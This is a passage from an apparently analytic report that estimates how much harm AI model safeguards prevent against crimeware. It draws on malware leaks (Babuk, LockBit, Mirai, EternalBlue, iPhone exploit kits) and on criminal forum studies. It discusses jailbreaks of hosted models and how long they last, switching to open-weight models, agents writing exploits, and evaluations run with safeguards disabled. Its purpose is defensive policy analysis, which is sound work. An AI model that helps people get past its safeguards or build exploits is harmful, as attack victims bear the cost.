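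The lottery comparison could overstate how much safeguards help, because makers who get past strong safeguards are probably more skilled and persistent than those who fail, and the same qualities help in building a successful product. Removing 99% of working tools might then remove far fewer than 99% of those that would have become popular.

The other reason is that a hit may depend more on demand than on luck. If thousands of people want an exploit kit, they may move to the best one available, even if there are only five. Grier and colleagues thought that many kits could replace any that disappeared, and Nappa and colleagues saw signs of such a move in 2012, when a ransomware group switched from Blackhole to a newer kit. In a market like that, one of the surviving tools will almost always become the hit, and the reduction in harm falls back toward 0.7%. The lottery model is more plausible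 for a small seller's one-off product, which most potential buyers never hear of, than for a well-known type of service whose customers can easily compare and switch.

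## Counting the users of tools that leak

Blackshades and Imminent Monitor had sellers, so police could count their buyers from customer profiles and payments. A leaked tool is free and leaves no such records. It also has no seller to arrest, and anyone with its source code can keep changing it. Courts convicted the creators of Mirai, a program that takes over devices such as routers and cameras, but *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes four variants that other people were still operating.

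Without customer lists, researchers have to count what users leave behind: samples (individual malware files), families (sets of samples that share code), groups (the names under which criminals demand money) and victims. One person can produce many samples, and one group can use several families, so none of these counts gives the number of users.

### Babuk's descendants

Babuk was a ransomware group that shut down in 2021, soon after it attacked the police department in Washington, D.C. Its ransomware builder leaked that June, according to The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators*, and its source code leaked in September. The code included a version for VMware ESXi, software that lets one physical server run many virtual computers. Large companies often use ESXi, and an attacker who encrypts one server's files can disable many systems at once.

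*Hypervisor Ransomware*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, traced ten families of ESXi ransomware to the Babuk leak. They emerged in late 2022 and the first half of 2023. Some reports give the number as nine, perhaps because the paper's list of files includes two programs from the Conti ransomware group that can be counted separately or as one. SentinelLABS expected that it had missed other families.

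The researchers first searched for an ungrammatical status message that Babuk's programmer had left in the code. They then built a reference copy of Babuk from the leaked source and compared how it and each suspect program searched for files, encrypted them and handled instructions. Some users had changed very little. The sample from the Play ransomware group still had the file name that Babuk's builder assigns by default.

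Shared code can mislead investigators, too. In February 2023, ransomware called ESXiArgs hit more than 3,800 organizations, and Cisco's security research group, Talos, listed it among Babuk's descendants. SentinelLABS found that the two had little in common except an encryption component that anyone can download legally. Its conclusion is more convincing because it compared the programs directly. If it is right, counting ESXiArgs as a descendant would wrongly add more than 3,800 victims to the estimated harm from the Babuk leak.

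SentinelLABS was also unsure about one of its ten families, which resembled ransomware from the REvil group. REvil's ESXi program was already in use in June 2021, three months before Babuk's source code leaked. SentinelLABS suggested that Babuk, Conti and REvil might have hired the same developer, in which case some of the similarities would not come from the leak.

Adoption seemed to take about a year, partly because researchers were slow to notice it. SentinelLABS saw few signs of reuse through early 2022 but acknowledged that security research concentrates on Windows and can miss trends in Linux malware, which includes ESXi ransomware. Trend Micro's *New Linux Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targets EXSi Devices* describes a Babuk-based program that attackers had used several times by May 2022, about eight months after the source leak. Demand probably rose later. Alex Delamotte, who wrote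 the SentinelLABS study, told SC Media that ESXiArgs had likely shown more criminals how valuable attacks on ESXi could be. So ESXiArgs, which contained none of Babuk's code, may have encouraged people to use it.

Nobody has published a total number of victims for Babuk's descendants. Cisco Talos found that one newcomer, RA Group, had attacked organizations in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and India. Counting the victims of established groups would overstate the effect of the leak. Play, for example, listed 165 victims in the first half of 2024, but it also had its own Windows ransomware, and the total isn't broken down by program.

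### The LockBit 3.0 builder

LockBit supplied ransomware to affiliates, who carried out the attacks and kept up to 80% of each ransom. On 21 September 2022, someone posted the builder for version 3.0 of the ransomware online. Trend Micro's *LockBit Attempts to Stay Afloat With a New Version* attributes the leak to a developer associated with the group, while Cisco Talos blames affiliates who disliked LockBit's policies.

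Other criminals used the builder almost at once. Kaspersky's *Lockbit leak, research opportunities on tools leaked from TAs* describes an intrusion that the security company investigated immediately after the leak. The attacker used LockBit's ransomware but signed the ransom note "National Hazard Agency" and gave different contact details. SC Media reported that the attacker demanded $3 million.

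Kaspersky later analyzed 396 samples of LockBit 3.0 and found that 312 came from the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*. The ransom notes in 77 of the 396 didn't mention LockBit, which Kaspersky took as a probable sign that people outside the LockBit group had made those samples. Most samples used the builder's default settings with few or no changes, so their makers were apparently in a hurry or not very interested in improving the product.

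These are counts of files, and the number of groups behind them is much less certain. The published accounts name only four: National Hazard Agency, Bl00dy, Buhti and GetLucky. The 77 files in Kaspersky's collection could come from as many as 77 outside users, but one group can easily produce dozens of files. Imitators who kept LockBit's name would add to the number of users, but their samples look like the work of real affiliates.

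Cisco Talos and the security company Rapid7 described the wider effects of such leaks but did not count LockBit's descendants separately. Talos reported a growing number of new ransomware variants from several leaks of builders and source code. For its *Ransomware Radar Report* (2024), Rapid7 compared the structure of ransomware programs active in 2023 and 2024 and found three large clusters that shared substantial code. Leaked builders could explain the clusters, but so could groups exchanging code or one group updating its own program.

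Counting users by group name is no more reliable than counting them by code. In early 2025, a group calling itself Babuk Locker 2.0 claimed at least 100 victims. Rapid7 researchers Allender and Sirokova examined its ransomware and found that it was LockBit 3.0. Many of the claimed victims had already appeared on other groups' lists. Someone counting by name would have wrongly attributed at least 100 victims to the Babuk leak, including some the group may never have attacked.

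### From one Mirai operator to dozens

Mirai infected internet-connected devices by trying common default passwords, then used the resulting network, or botnet, to flood websites and other targets with traffic. Its author released the source code on 30 September 2016. Softpedia's *Mirai botnet continues to grow after source code leak* (2016) reported that the author hoped copycats would help hide the original botnet.

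In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai's use after its source code became public, until the end of February 2017. They extracted the addresses of control servers from more than 1,000 samples and grouped servers that had shared any infrastructure, which gave 33 groups, including the original. They couldn't prove that each group had a different operator, so 33 is an estimate of the number of users.

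Newer botnets overtook the original within about two weeks of the release. On 21 October, one of them attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and others. This botnet appeared to be the largest, yet the researchers saw no sign that its operator had developed the malware further. From late September to the end of February, they recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks on 5,046 targets.

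The number of infected devices grew much less than the number of operators. Antonakakis and colleagues measured 200,000 to 300,000 infected devices in September, a brief peak of 600,000 in late November and about 100,000 by the end of February. Softpedia had reported in October that copycats had more than doubled the size of the botnet, but the measurements show no lasting increase of that kind. The November peak came after someone added an exploit for another type of router, which they probably couldn't have done with a builder alone. It faded once a German telecom company had patched its customers' routers.

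One reason is that the operators competed for the same devices. Mirai removed rival malware, including other versions of Mirai, from each device it infected. Operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers. In the resale formula, each user does the same harm, h, however many others there are. With Mirai, h probably fell as more people joined, and multiplying the original operator's harm by 33 would greatly overstate the total.

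Sample counts would be even more misleading. In *Tracking Mirai variants*, Liu and Wang (2018) had more than 32,000 Mirai samples to classify, about 1,000 for every group of control servers in the earlier study.

### Exploits that pass between groups

An exploit can do enormous damage even if very few people use it. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw. On 12 May, the WannaCry ransomware began using EternalBlue to spread by itself, and it is estimated to have infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. NotPetya, which destroyed data while posing as ransomware, began using the exploit on 27 June. The White House estimated NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, although NotPetya also spread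 in other ways.

The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya. Both already had capable hackers, so the leak gave existing attackers another tool. An estimate based on the number of users would have missed nearly all the harm, because these two attacks spread on their own.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. Google first saw the kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using the same kit on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on many fake financial websites, where it stole cryptocurrency. The kit compromised thousands of iPhones, according to Underhill's *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Compromises Thousands of iPhones* (2026).

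Google confirmed that all three groups had the Coruna kit but couldn't establish how it passed between them. It suspected an active market in "second hand" exploits, so the kit may have spread through a series of private sales and not a leak. Either way, its users became less selective as it spread. The Russian group had delivered it only to chosen iPhone users from one region, while the criminals attacked iPhone users anywhere. The exploits contained detailed documentation in native English. Google also noticed comments in the criminals' own data-stealing software that a language model might have written. If so, the criminals used AI to adapt what they did with the exploits.

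A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, definitely leaked. Several groups had already used it when a version appeared online, a week after researchers identified it (Schneier, 2026, *DarkSword Malware*). *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack* (Jungco, 2026) reported the leak on 24 March. Two days later, the security company Proofpoint saw a Russia-linked group, TA446, sending emails that directed iPhone users to the kit.

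### How quickly others reuse a leaked tool

The table gives the first reuse that researchers observed, so the real delays may be shorter.

| Tool | What became available | First observed reuse | Known spread | Evidence of victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus | Source code, about May 2011 | Same year | At least three derived families | 712 new botnets in 22 months |
| Mirai | Source code, September 2016 | About two weeks | Up to 32 new botnets (estimated) | 5,046 targets in five months, including the original's |
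| EternalBlue | Exploit, April 2017 | Four weeks | Two major attacks | Hundreds of thousands of computers (estimated) |
| Babuk | Source code, September 2021 | About eight months for ESXi | Ten ESXi families | Attacks in several countries, no total |
| LockBit 3.0 | Builder, September 2022 | Almost immediate | At least four outside groups | Individual attacks, no reliable total |
| Coruna | Exploit kit, no confirmed leak | A few months between groups | Three groups | Thousands of iPhones |
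| DarkSword | Exploit kit, March 2026 | Days | TA446, besides earlier users | Targeted emails, no total |

The delay between a tool's leak and its use by new attackers seems to depend on how much work they still have to do. LockBit's builder produced finished ransomware, so an attacker who was already inside a company's network could use it the same day. Babuk's ESXi users had to work with source code for a kind of system that few ransomware developers knew well. Mirai was also source code, but it could find and infect devices automatically, and its new operators needed only weeks.

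These leaks are famous, so like the best-selling crimeware, they are a poor guide to ordinary tools. Many leaked programs probably attract no users. Even the famous ones have few known users compared with the thousands who bought Blackshades. This is partly because a seller's records include buyers who never attack anyone, while researchers see only people who used the leaked tool and left enough evidence to identify it.

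### Families, groups and attacks

Counts of new ransomware families depend heavily on how a family is defined. Rapid7 counted 43 new families in 2023. Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told The Record that his team had identified 88 "new" variants in the first four months of that year, most of them recycled code. His team counts small modifications that others presumably treat as the same family.

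Family counts can also fall while attacks rise. Rapid7 counted 55% fewer new ransomware families in 2023 than in 2022. But in the first half of 2024, ransomware groups named 2,611 victims on their websites, 23% more than a year earlier. This may be because more groups were sharing the same few programs.

The number of groups is not a much better measure. An average of 40 groups a month were naming victims in the first half of 2024, up from 24 a year earlier. Each active group named about 11 victims a month, down from 15, so the number of groups grew much faster than the number of victims. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* also found that new groups kept appearing while the number of victims stayed almost the same, at 1,607 in the second quarter and 1,592 in the third. These totals come from the criminals themselves and mostly leave out victims who paid quickly.

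Estimating the number of attacks from the number of users requires knowing how many attacks each user makes. Murray and colleagues compared the number of LockBit's known victims with the number of its affiliates at several points, and also looked at two individual affiliates. Their figures imply roughly three to six successful attacks per affiliate each year. Affiliates have an established group behind them, so someone working alone with a leaked builder may manage fewer.

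Suppose a leak leads to ten new families. If each has one user who makes five attacks a year, that adds 50 attacks a year, or about 1% of the victims named by all groups at the 2024 rate. If each family instead belongs to a group of average size, it adds about 770 attacks a year, or 15%. The number of families is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the leak's effect was minor or major.

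### New attackers or new tools

Even an accurate count of attacks with a leaked tool wouldn't show how many the leak caused, because some users would have attacked anyway with something else. The best evidence on this comes from Zeus, a kit for stealing from online bank accounts. Criminals had paid thousands of dollars for it, according to Broadcom, before its source code became freely available around May 2011. Several security companies predicted more attacks.

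Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, in *Why Them?*, tested that prediction with about 11,000 instruction files that Zeus botnets sent to infected computers between 2009 and early 2013. They identified each botnet by its encryption key. In the 28 months before the leak, they saw 1,334 botnets that did not continue afterward, about 48 a month. In the 22 months after it, they saw 712 new ones, about 33 a month. The number of websites attacked did not grow either, averaging about 600 a month over the whole period.

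The researchers suspected that something other than software was holding the criminals back. To steal from a bank account, criminals usually need a money mule, who receives the stolen funds and passes them on, and free malware doesn't provide more mules. A security architect at a multinational bank told the researchers that the bank regarded mules as the attackers' most expensive and vulnerable resource.

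The comparison has weaknesses. One criminal can run several botnets, and the fall in new botnets after the leak doesn't show that the leak had no effect, since the number might have fallen further without it. The data may also have missed some of the leaked tool's descendants. IBM names two, Ice IX and Citadel, and describes a third that was attacking customers of Canadian banks in 2014, after the study's data ended. If criminals moved to versions the researchers couldn't track, the apparent decline could be partly a change of software. Still, a large wave of new attackers should have shown up at least in the number of banks and other sites under attack.

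No ransomware study makes as direct a comparison, but the known users of Babuk's code include several established groups. Leaked chats from early 2021 show that Conti was struggling to make its ESXi ransomware work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after Babuk's source code leaked. Play had no known Linux version of its ransomware before the one SentinelLABS found. Ransom House had claimed to steal data without encrypting anything, but later adopted encryption. For these groups, the leak may have opened up new targets or new ways to pressure victims, so it could have increased harm even without adding attackers.

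TA446's case looks more like a simple change of tools. According to Security Affairs' *Russia-linked APT TA446 uses DarkSword exploit to target iPhone users*, the group had been emailing password-protected files that installed a different program. After DarkSword leaked, it sent links to the exploit kit instead. It also sent more emails than usual, which may have been because of the new tool or may have been a coincidence.

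The best evidence that leaks create attackers comes from builders that are cheap and easy to use. Cisco Talos found that people using several new variants based on leaked code demanded ransoms of between $3.50 and $4,390, whereas well-known groups typically demanded millions. Talos suggested that many of these people were beginners or worked alone. If so, the leaks brought in new attackers who each did relatively little financial damage. Even if each victim paid $4,390, it would take more than 680 of them to match the single demand from National Hazard Agency.

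An attacker with a ransomware builder also still has much of the work to do. Securelist's *Using the LockBit builder to generate targeted ransomware* describes a later attack in which the intruder got an administrator's password before generating a custom version of LockBit. Free ransomware is of little use to someone who can't get into a company's network, and intruders with that ability may have had other ransomware to choose from.

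An estimate should therefore separate the two kinds of user:

harm added by a leak = new attackers × harm each does + existing attackers × increase in the harm each does

Suppose that 40 people use a leaked tool (the numbers are invented). Ten are new and make one attack a year each. The other 30 were already making five attacks a year each and now make six. Together they use the tool in 190 attacks a year, but the leak added only 40 of them. If the existing attackers had switched to the tool without attacking more often, the leak would have added ten.

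When a tool made with an AI model leaks, the number of new attackers depends largely on how much of the crime the tool can carry out. Mirai found its own victims and needed no money mules, so people could start attacking almost as soon as they had the code. Users of a leaked ransomware program like GTG-5004's would still have to break into a network and collect the ransom themselves, so a sudden wave of new attackers is less likely. If a model helped someone build a tool that also handled the break-in, a leak could add many more attackers.

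## Allowing for tools that age and need upkeep

Most tools eventually stop working unless someone maintains them, but the resale formula assumes that a tool works equally well all year. If the maker maintains the tool and needs the model's help to do it, safeguards that failed to stop the first version could still stop the next one.

### Why some code lasts longer

An exploit works only on software that still has the flaw, so a patched computer is safe from every copy of it. Ransomware's encryption code, by contrast, relies on ordinary functions for reading and writing files. Software companies can't remove those functions because legitimate programs need them, so no patch makes the code obsolete. For instance, LockBit's ransomware builder leaked in September 2022, and the group calling itself Babuk Locker 2.0 was still using LockBit 3.0 in early 2025.

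A single attack can combine both kinds of code. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes criminals who used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to install ransomware that investigators labeled as a LockBit variant. The exploit didn't work against organizations that had installed the SharePoint patches released in late July 2025, but the criminals could keep the ransomware and look for another way in.

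Antivirus companies can still update their products to recognize ransomware or any other program. One sign that such tools age slowly is the decline of Beacon, part of a commercial security-testing product that criminals often misuse to control computers. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found Beacon in more than a quarter of its cases in 2021 but only 2% in 2025, Help Net Security reported. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from better detection rather than criminals' changing preferences.

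Tools that depend on a server can fail much sooner. Exploit-kit servers lasted a median of 16 hours in the study by Nappa and colleagues. A customer who rents a kit gets a replacement server from the operator, but someone with a copy of a program may be unable to connect it to a new server once the maker has gone.

### How long victims take to patch

Organizations patch slowly, even when attackers are already using a flaw. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches examined how more than 13,000 organizations dealt with flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited. The organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to find flaws.

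Suppose, for illustration, that nobody updates an exploit and the number of computers vulnerable to it halves every 43 days. Over its whole life, the exploit then does as much harm as it would in 62 days at full strength, and about 38% of that harm comes in the first 30 days.

In practice, an exploit tends to keep working on a small share of systems long after most are fixed. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement of Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. The measurement found that 3% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were still vulnerable almost two months after the flaw was disclosed. Criminals sometimes find these remaining systems worth attacking. Stock, Livshits and Zorn report in *Kizzle* that in 2014 the Nuclear exploit kit still included an exploit for an Adobe Reader flaw from 2010. They took this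 as a sign that usable flaws were hard to find.

### How quickly new exploits appear

A maker can keep an exploit kit useful by adding exploits for newer flaws, and attackers are exploiting new flaws sooner. For 2018, Mandiant measured an average of 63 days from a patch's release to the first exploitation. The average had fallen to −1 day by 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

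Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalog. The median fell from 8.5 days to five and the mean from 61 days to 28.5, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. The two companies' measurements start and end at different events, so their figures don't conflict.

Rapid7 credits AI and automation with much of the speed-up, but Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Attackers studying patches can't explain a negative average time to exploit, because the patches didn't exist yet.

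Direct tests give better evidence of what AI can do with a patch. For each of 100 real flaws, Wijayadi and colleagues gave AI agents the old and new versions of a program, without the source code or any description of the flaw. An agent running GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 88% of the tasks and turned it into a working attack in 20%. The figures were 85% and 6% for Claude Opus 5, and 64% and zero for the Chinese model Kimi K3. When the researchers switched on standard protections that make programs harder to attack, the GPT-5.6 agent could repeat only two of its 20 successes. The researchers ran the main tests with AI safeguards disabled, so the results show what a maker could gain by getting past them.

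The work is easier when the attacker can read the source code of the fix. *PoCEvolve* (2026) describes a system that generates demonstrations of flaws from such fixes. It succeeded on 79.5% of flaws with the model Qwen3.7-Plus, at an average cost of about 25 cents each, and on 58.4% with the much older GPT-4o-mini, at about 9 cents each. A demonstration only proves that someone can trigger the flaw, and it may need much more work before anyone would pay for it.

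Attackers sometimes don't need the patch to find an exploit. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found one before the patch was public, from only a rough idea of the flaw.

Criminals have begun to automate this work. In November 2026, Google reported finding an exposed server with an AI system that examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed and attacked computers that hadn't installed the updates. The server also held stolen data, but Google did not disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

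### What changed inside exploit kits

Stock and colleagues built Kizzle, a system that automatically detects new versions of exploit kits. To design it, they measured how kits changed in 2014. A kit's code has an outer layer that hides its contents and an inner part that contains the exploits. Over three months, the Nuclear kit's author made 13 small changes to the outer layer, about one a week, and only one of them altered how that layer worked. The inner part changed about once every six weeks, once to add a check for antivirus software and once to add an exploit. The author removed nothing.

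The team also compared the inner code of four kits from day to day during August. In three, the code changed little over the month, often by only a few percent. The fourth, RIG, could change by half overnight, but mostly because its code was short and included web addresses that kept changing.

Even small changes could defeat antivirus software for a while. After the Angler kit changed on 13 August, a widely used commercial product missed many of its samples until about 19 August. The product's results for all of August varied greatly between kits.

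| Kit | Samples | Missed by the commercial product | Missed by Kizzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angler | 40,026 | 4,213 (11%) | 196 |
| Sweet Orange | 11,315 | 2 (almost none) | 1 |
| Nuclear | 6,106 | 1,671 (27%) | 8 |
| RIG | 1,409 | 30 (2%) | 144 |

Overall, the commercial product missed about 10% of the samples and Kizzle missed 0.6%. The paper's printed total for the commercial product is higher, apparently because it counts Nuclear twice. Kizzle recognized new versions by their familiar inner code, then wrote a rule to detect the new outer layer. It could process a day's samples in about 90 minutes. Stock and colleagues compared Kizzle with only one commercial product, using one month of data, and today's antivirus software may respond much faster.

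The most important finding for an AI company is that the frequent changes were the easy ones. Stock and colleagues thought that a kit's author could make some of them within minutes. Many makers could do this alone or with a weak model, so blocking a strong model's help would hardly slow them down. Adding an exploit is much harder, but Nuclear's author did it only once in three months. At that rate, safeguards would have about four good chances a year to stop a kit's upkeep.

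If antivirus products recognize a kit's inner code, as Kizzle does, superficial changes won't evade them for long, and the maker has to rewrite more of the kit. Better detection can therefore make a model's safeguards more valuable, provided the maker needs the model for the rewriting.

### The value of a second chance

Let u be the chance that a maker gets a working update when a tool needs one. If it needs one every month, it works for the first month, has a chance u of working for a second, u² for a third, and so on. This gives

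average life in months = 1 + u + u² + … = 1 / (1 − u)

Suppose, with percentages invented for illustration, that u is the chance that a tool gets the update it needs each month. If u is 90%, the tool lasts 10 months on average, and if u is 50%, it lasts two. If users do the same amount of harm every month, safeguards that lower u from 90% to 50% prevent 80% of the harm, even though they didn't stop the first version. If we count only the first year, they prevent 72%, because 28% of the tools with the higher chance would have lasted beyond that year, and their later harm is left out.

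Holding u to 50% is hard because a maker who can try ten times a month has a 50% chance of at least one success even if each try has only about a 7% chance. But usage monitoring gives the company another chance to catch the maker each time they return. If u is 90%, but the company catches the maker and permanently ends their access before they finish one in five updates, the tool's average life falls from 10 months to 3.6.

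The 80% cut also applies only to a single tool. When a tool stops working, its users may switch to one from another maker. If new tools appear at random times, the share of the time that users have at least one working tool is

1 − e^(−new tools per month × average life in months)

The table combines this with the earlier illustrative values of q, the chance that a maker gets a first version (0.5 without safeguards and 0.005 with them). It assumes that any working tool can supply everyone.

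| Makers who try each year | No safeguards | Safeguards affect first versions only | Safeguards affect updates too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 34% | 8% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 57% |

Tools last 10 months on average in the first two columns of results and two months in the last. With 1,000 makers, safeguards that only make first versions harder to get reduce the time a working tool is available by about 2%. Safeguards that also make updates harder to get reduce it by 43%. This is well below 80% because new tools keep replacing the ones that lapse, but far above the 0.7% that the resale formula gave for 1,000 makers.

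These results depend on choosing the right value for u. Makers who got past the safeguards once are more skilled than most, and they may still have a jailbreak that works. An estimate of u should therefore come from how often successful testers succeed again, especially after the developer has updated its safeguards. The average success rate of all testers would underestimate u.

How long tools last also depends on whether the same makers keep succeeding. If half of them can always get an update and the other half never can, u still averages 50%, but the average tool works for 6.5 months of its first year, compared with two months if every maker has a 50% chance each time. A developer can reduce this effect by finding and fixing the jailbreaks used by the makers who keep succeeding.

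### When makers don't need to come back

Some tools need little upkeep. If a ransomware program still encrypts files after three years, safeguards get few further chances to block its maker's queries, unless antivirus products force the maker to keep changing it. Slow patching also reduces these chances, because a maker has less reason to add a new exploit while many victims are still vulnerable to the old one.

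Other tools need upkeep but don't need the model for it. A skilled programmer may maintain them, even a stranger if the source code has leaked. Makers also copy from competitors. The antivirus check that appeared in the Nuclear exploit kit, for example, had been in RIG since May, and Stock and colleagues saw new exploits spread quickly from one kit to another. The upkeep calculation better fits makers who depend on the model, as GTG-5004 seemed to.

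Safeguards also achieve less when the tool's maker can get some updates elsewhere. Suppose another source can supply each needed update 80% of the time, independently of the model. The maker's chance of getting each update is then 98% without safeguards and 90% with them. The tool works for an average of 10.8 months of its first year without safeguards and 7.2 months with them, a cut of 33%, compared with 72% when the maker has no other source. If the other source always works, safeguards on updates have no effect.

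That source may be an open-weight model. In *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article for the investment firm a16z, Ezra and Zhang (2026) describe an operator who directed a few hundred AI agents at PaperCut, print-management software that many schools and offices use. The agents, which ran on a cheap open-weight model, wrote exploits for two flaws made public four days earlier, and the first break-in came less than four hours after the work began. Kimi K3 produced no working attacks in CyberBinGym, which suggests that some exploits are still out of reach for weaker models, but its task was harder because it had no description of the flaws.

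The PaperCut campaign also shows how much damage an attacker can do before a tool needs its first update. When the main attack began the next morning, it compromised 11 organizations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that the campaign hit 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang put the number of compromised organizations at 395, half of them schools.

A tool like this does most of its harm at the start. If it does $1 million of harm in the first month and $20,000 in each later month (invented figures), cutting its average life from 10 months to two reduces the total by about 14%, from $1.18 million to $1.02 million.

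## Subtracting what criminals already have

Blocking a tool prevents harm only if the people who wanted it can't get something nearly as good. If safeguards block AI-made ransomware and a would-be buyer attacks the same companies with another seller's ransomware, the victims are no better off. An estimate of the harm that safeguards prevent has to subtract the harm those buyers would still do with other tools.

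Buyers can use existing crimeware, much of it cheap or free. A crimeware maker can hire a human programmer, use another company's hosted model or run an open-weight model. Whether other hosted models belong in the baseline depends on who is deciding. A company choosing how strictly to protect its own model can reasonably count its competitors' models, as Anthropic did when it argued that weaker models could reproduce the disputed Fable 5 outputs. A government deciding whether to require safeguards from every company should leave them out, because the rule would change what those models allow. If the government counted them, each company could excuse weak safeguards by pointing to the others.

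A substitute also has to suit the person using it. A skilled programmer can use a weaker model and fix its mistakes, but someone who buys ransomware because they can't program needs another finished product.

### What criminals say on open forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, March 2026, later revised) provides the most detailed evidence on how ordinary cybercriminals use AI. It uses a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. A keyword search found 97,895 threads about AI that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

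The researchers read 3,202 of these threads closely. They picked about 300 at random and another 300 to cover a range of topics. The rest were threads that a language model flagged as apparently about "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language requests while paying little attention to the code. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

Premade scripts still dominated. Their developers sold them, or gave them away once they had lost enough of their effectiveness. The researchers found no serious malware for sale that incorporated a language model, and no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new software flaw. People who could already program saved some time by asking a chatbot about error messages instead of looking them up. Novices gained little from AI coding tools and were usually better off with a premade script.

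The forums also contain some of the best evidence that safeguards work. Early jailbreaks of the mainstream models often worked, but after late 2024 users complained that working ones were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Some switched to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model never changes, but found them slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues concluded that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back novices and make misuse harder to scale up, even when a determined person can get around them.

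This evidence consists of what people chose to post, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. It also suggests that criminals could already do a lot of harm without AI. A novice who gave up on jailbreaking a chatbot could still download a script, so the safeguards may have frustrated many people but prevented few attacks.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and found a clear change. From January, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. They mostly used it to write the ordinary software that an illegal business needs, not malware. Newcomers complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, while others announced finished AI-assisted projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' defenses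 were fairly successful.

The 2026 findings rest on a weaker sample. A language model selected 548 of the 575 threads the team read. When the team used the same method on the earlier data, it found that threads chosen this way would be "wholly misleading" on their own because they overrepresent vibe coding. The sample may therefore exaggerate how widely AI coding had spread. It is less likely to have produced the finding that novices were struggling, since a search for people using AI to code should also find those who succeeded.

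Many people in the 2026 threads also reported that prices for software work were dropping and freelance jobs were becoming scarce. If so, a maker who can't get help from a model can hire a person more cheaply than before. Hughes and colleagues worry that layoffs could push skilled developers into crime, which would raise the baseline further.

The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about invitation-only groups, large criminal organizations or people who only talk privately. Someone with a profitable method also has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that if AI had produced major gains, people would be selling tools, guides and services based on them, as they did with earlier innovations.

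That reply is convincing for techniques but less so for finished products. A seller doesn't have to tell customers that AI wrote the code, and the keyword search would miss a sales thread that never mentions AI. Ransomware like GTG-5004's could look like any other premade tool. The study therefore shows that plenty of premade crimeware was available to buyers, but it doesn't show how much of it a model had helped to write.

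### How much AI-linked malware reaches real computers

Malware samples provide a check that doesn't depend on what criminals say. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 samples with some connection to AI. It searched for them in records from computers that the company protects. Only 12 samples, or 3%, had appeared on those computers, and the company's products had blocked all 12.

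The samples came from the company's own malware analysis system, a public scanning site and published research. Unit 42 deliberately collected a broad set, which included malware that called a language model while running and ordinary malware that used an AI company's name as bait. Most of the samples that never reached a customer were demonstrations by researchers, files that security teams had uploaded to test their own defenses, or conventional malware with AI branding. Some of the demonstration ransomware demanded payment to an address from which nobody could collect it.

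Eight of the 12 samples that did reach customers were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, according to Unit 42's list of files (Unit 42 gives the number as seven in its text). Several research teams believe a language model helped write FunkSec. The other four samples had a looser connection to AI. One was a fake recipe app, and Unit 42 included another because criminals had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait.

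The 3% figure is not the share of AI-made malware that does harm, because the 405 samples exclude any ordinary-looking program that a model wrote without leaving a trace. The number of samples is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since samples vary widely in reach. The fake recipe app alone turned up at more than 50 organizations. Unit 42 gave no figure for how much conventional malware reaches customers, so the low rate may not be specific to AI.

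The analysis came out in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run only from December 2024 to June 2025, so they can't show whether criminals used a sample that first appeared later. The study is good evidence that much of the "AI malware" in public collections in mid-2025 was experimental, but it provides very little evidence about what criminals could do with the models of late 2026.

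### What criminal AI services deliver

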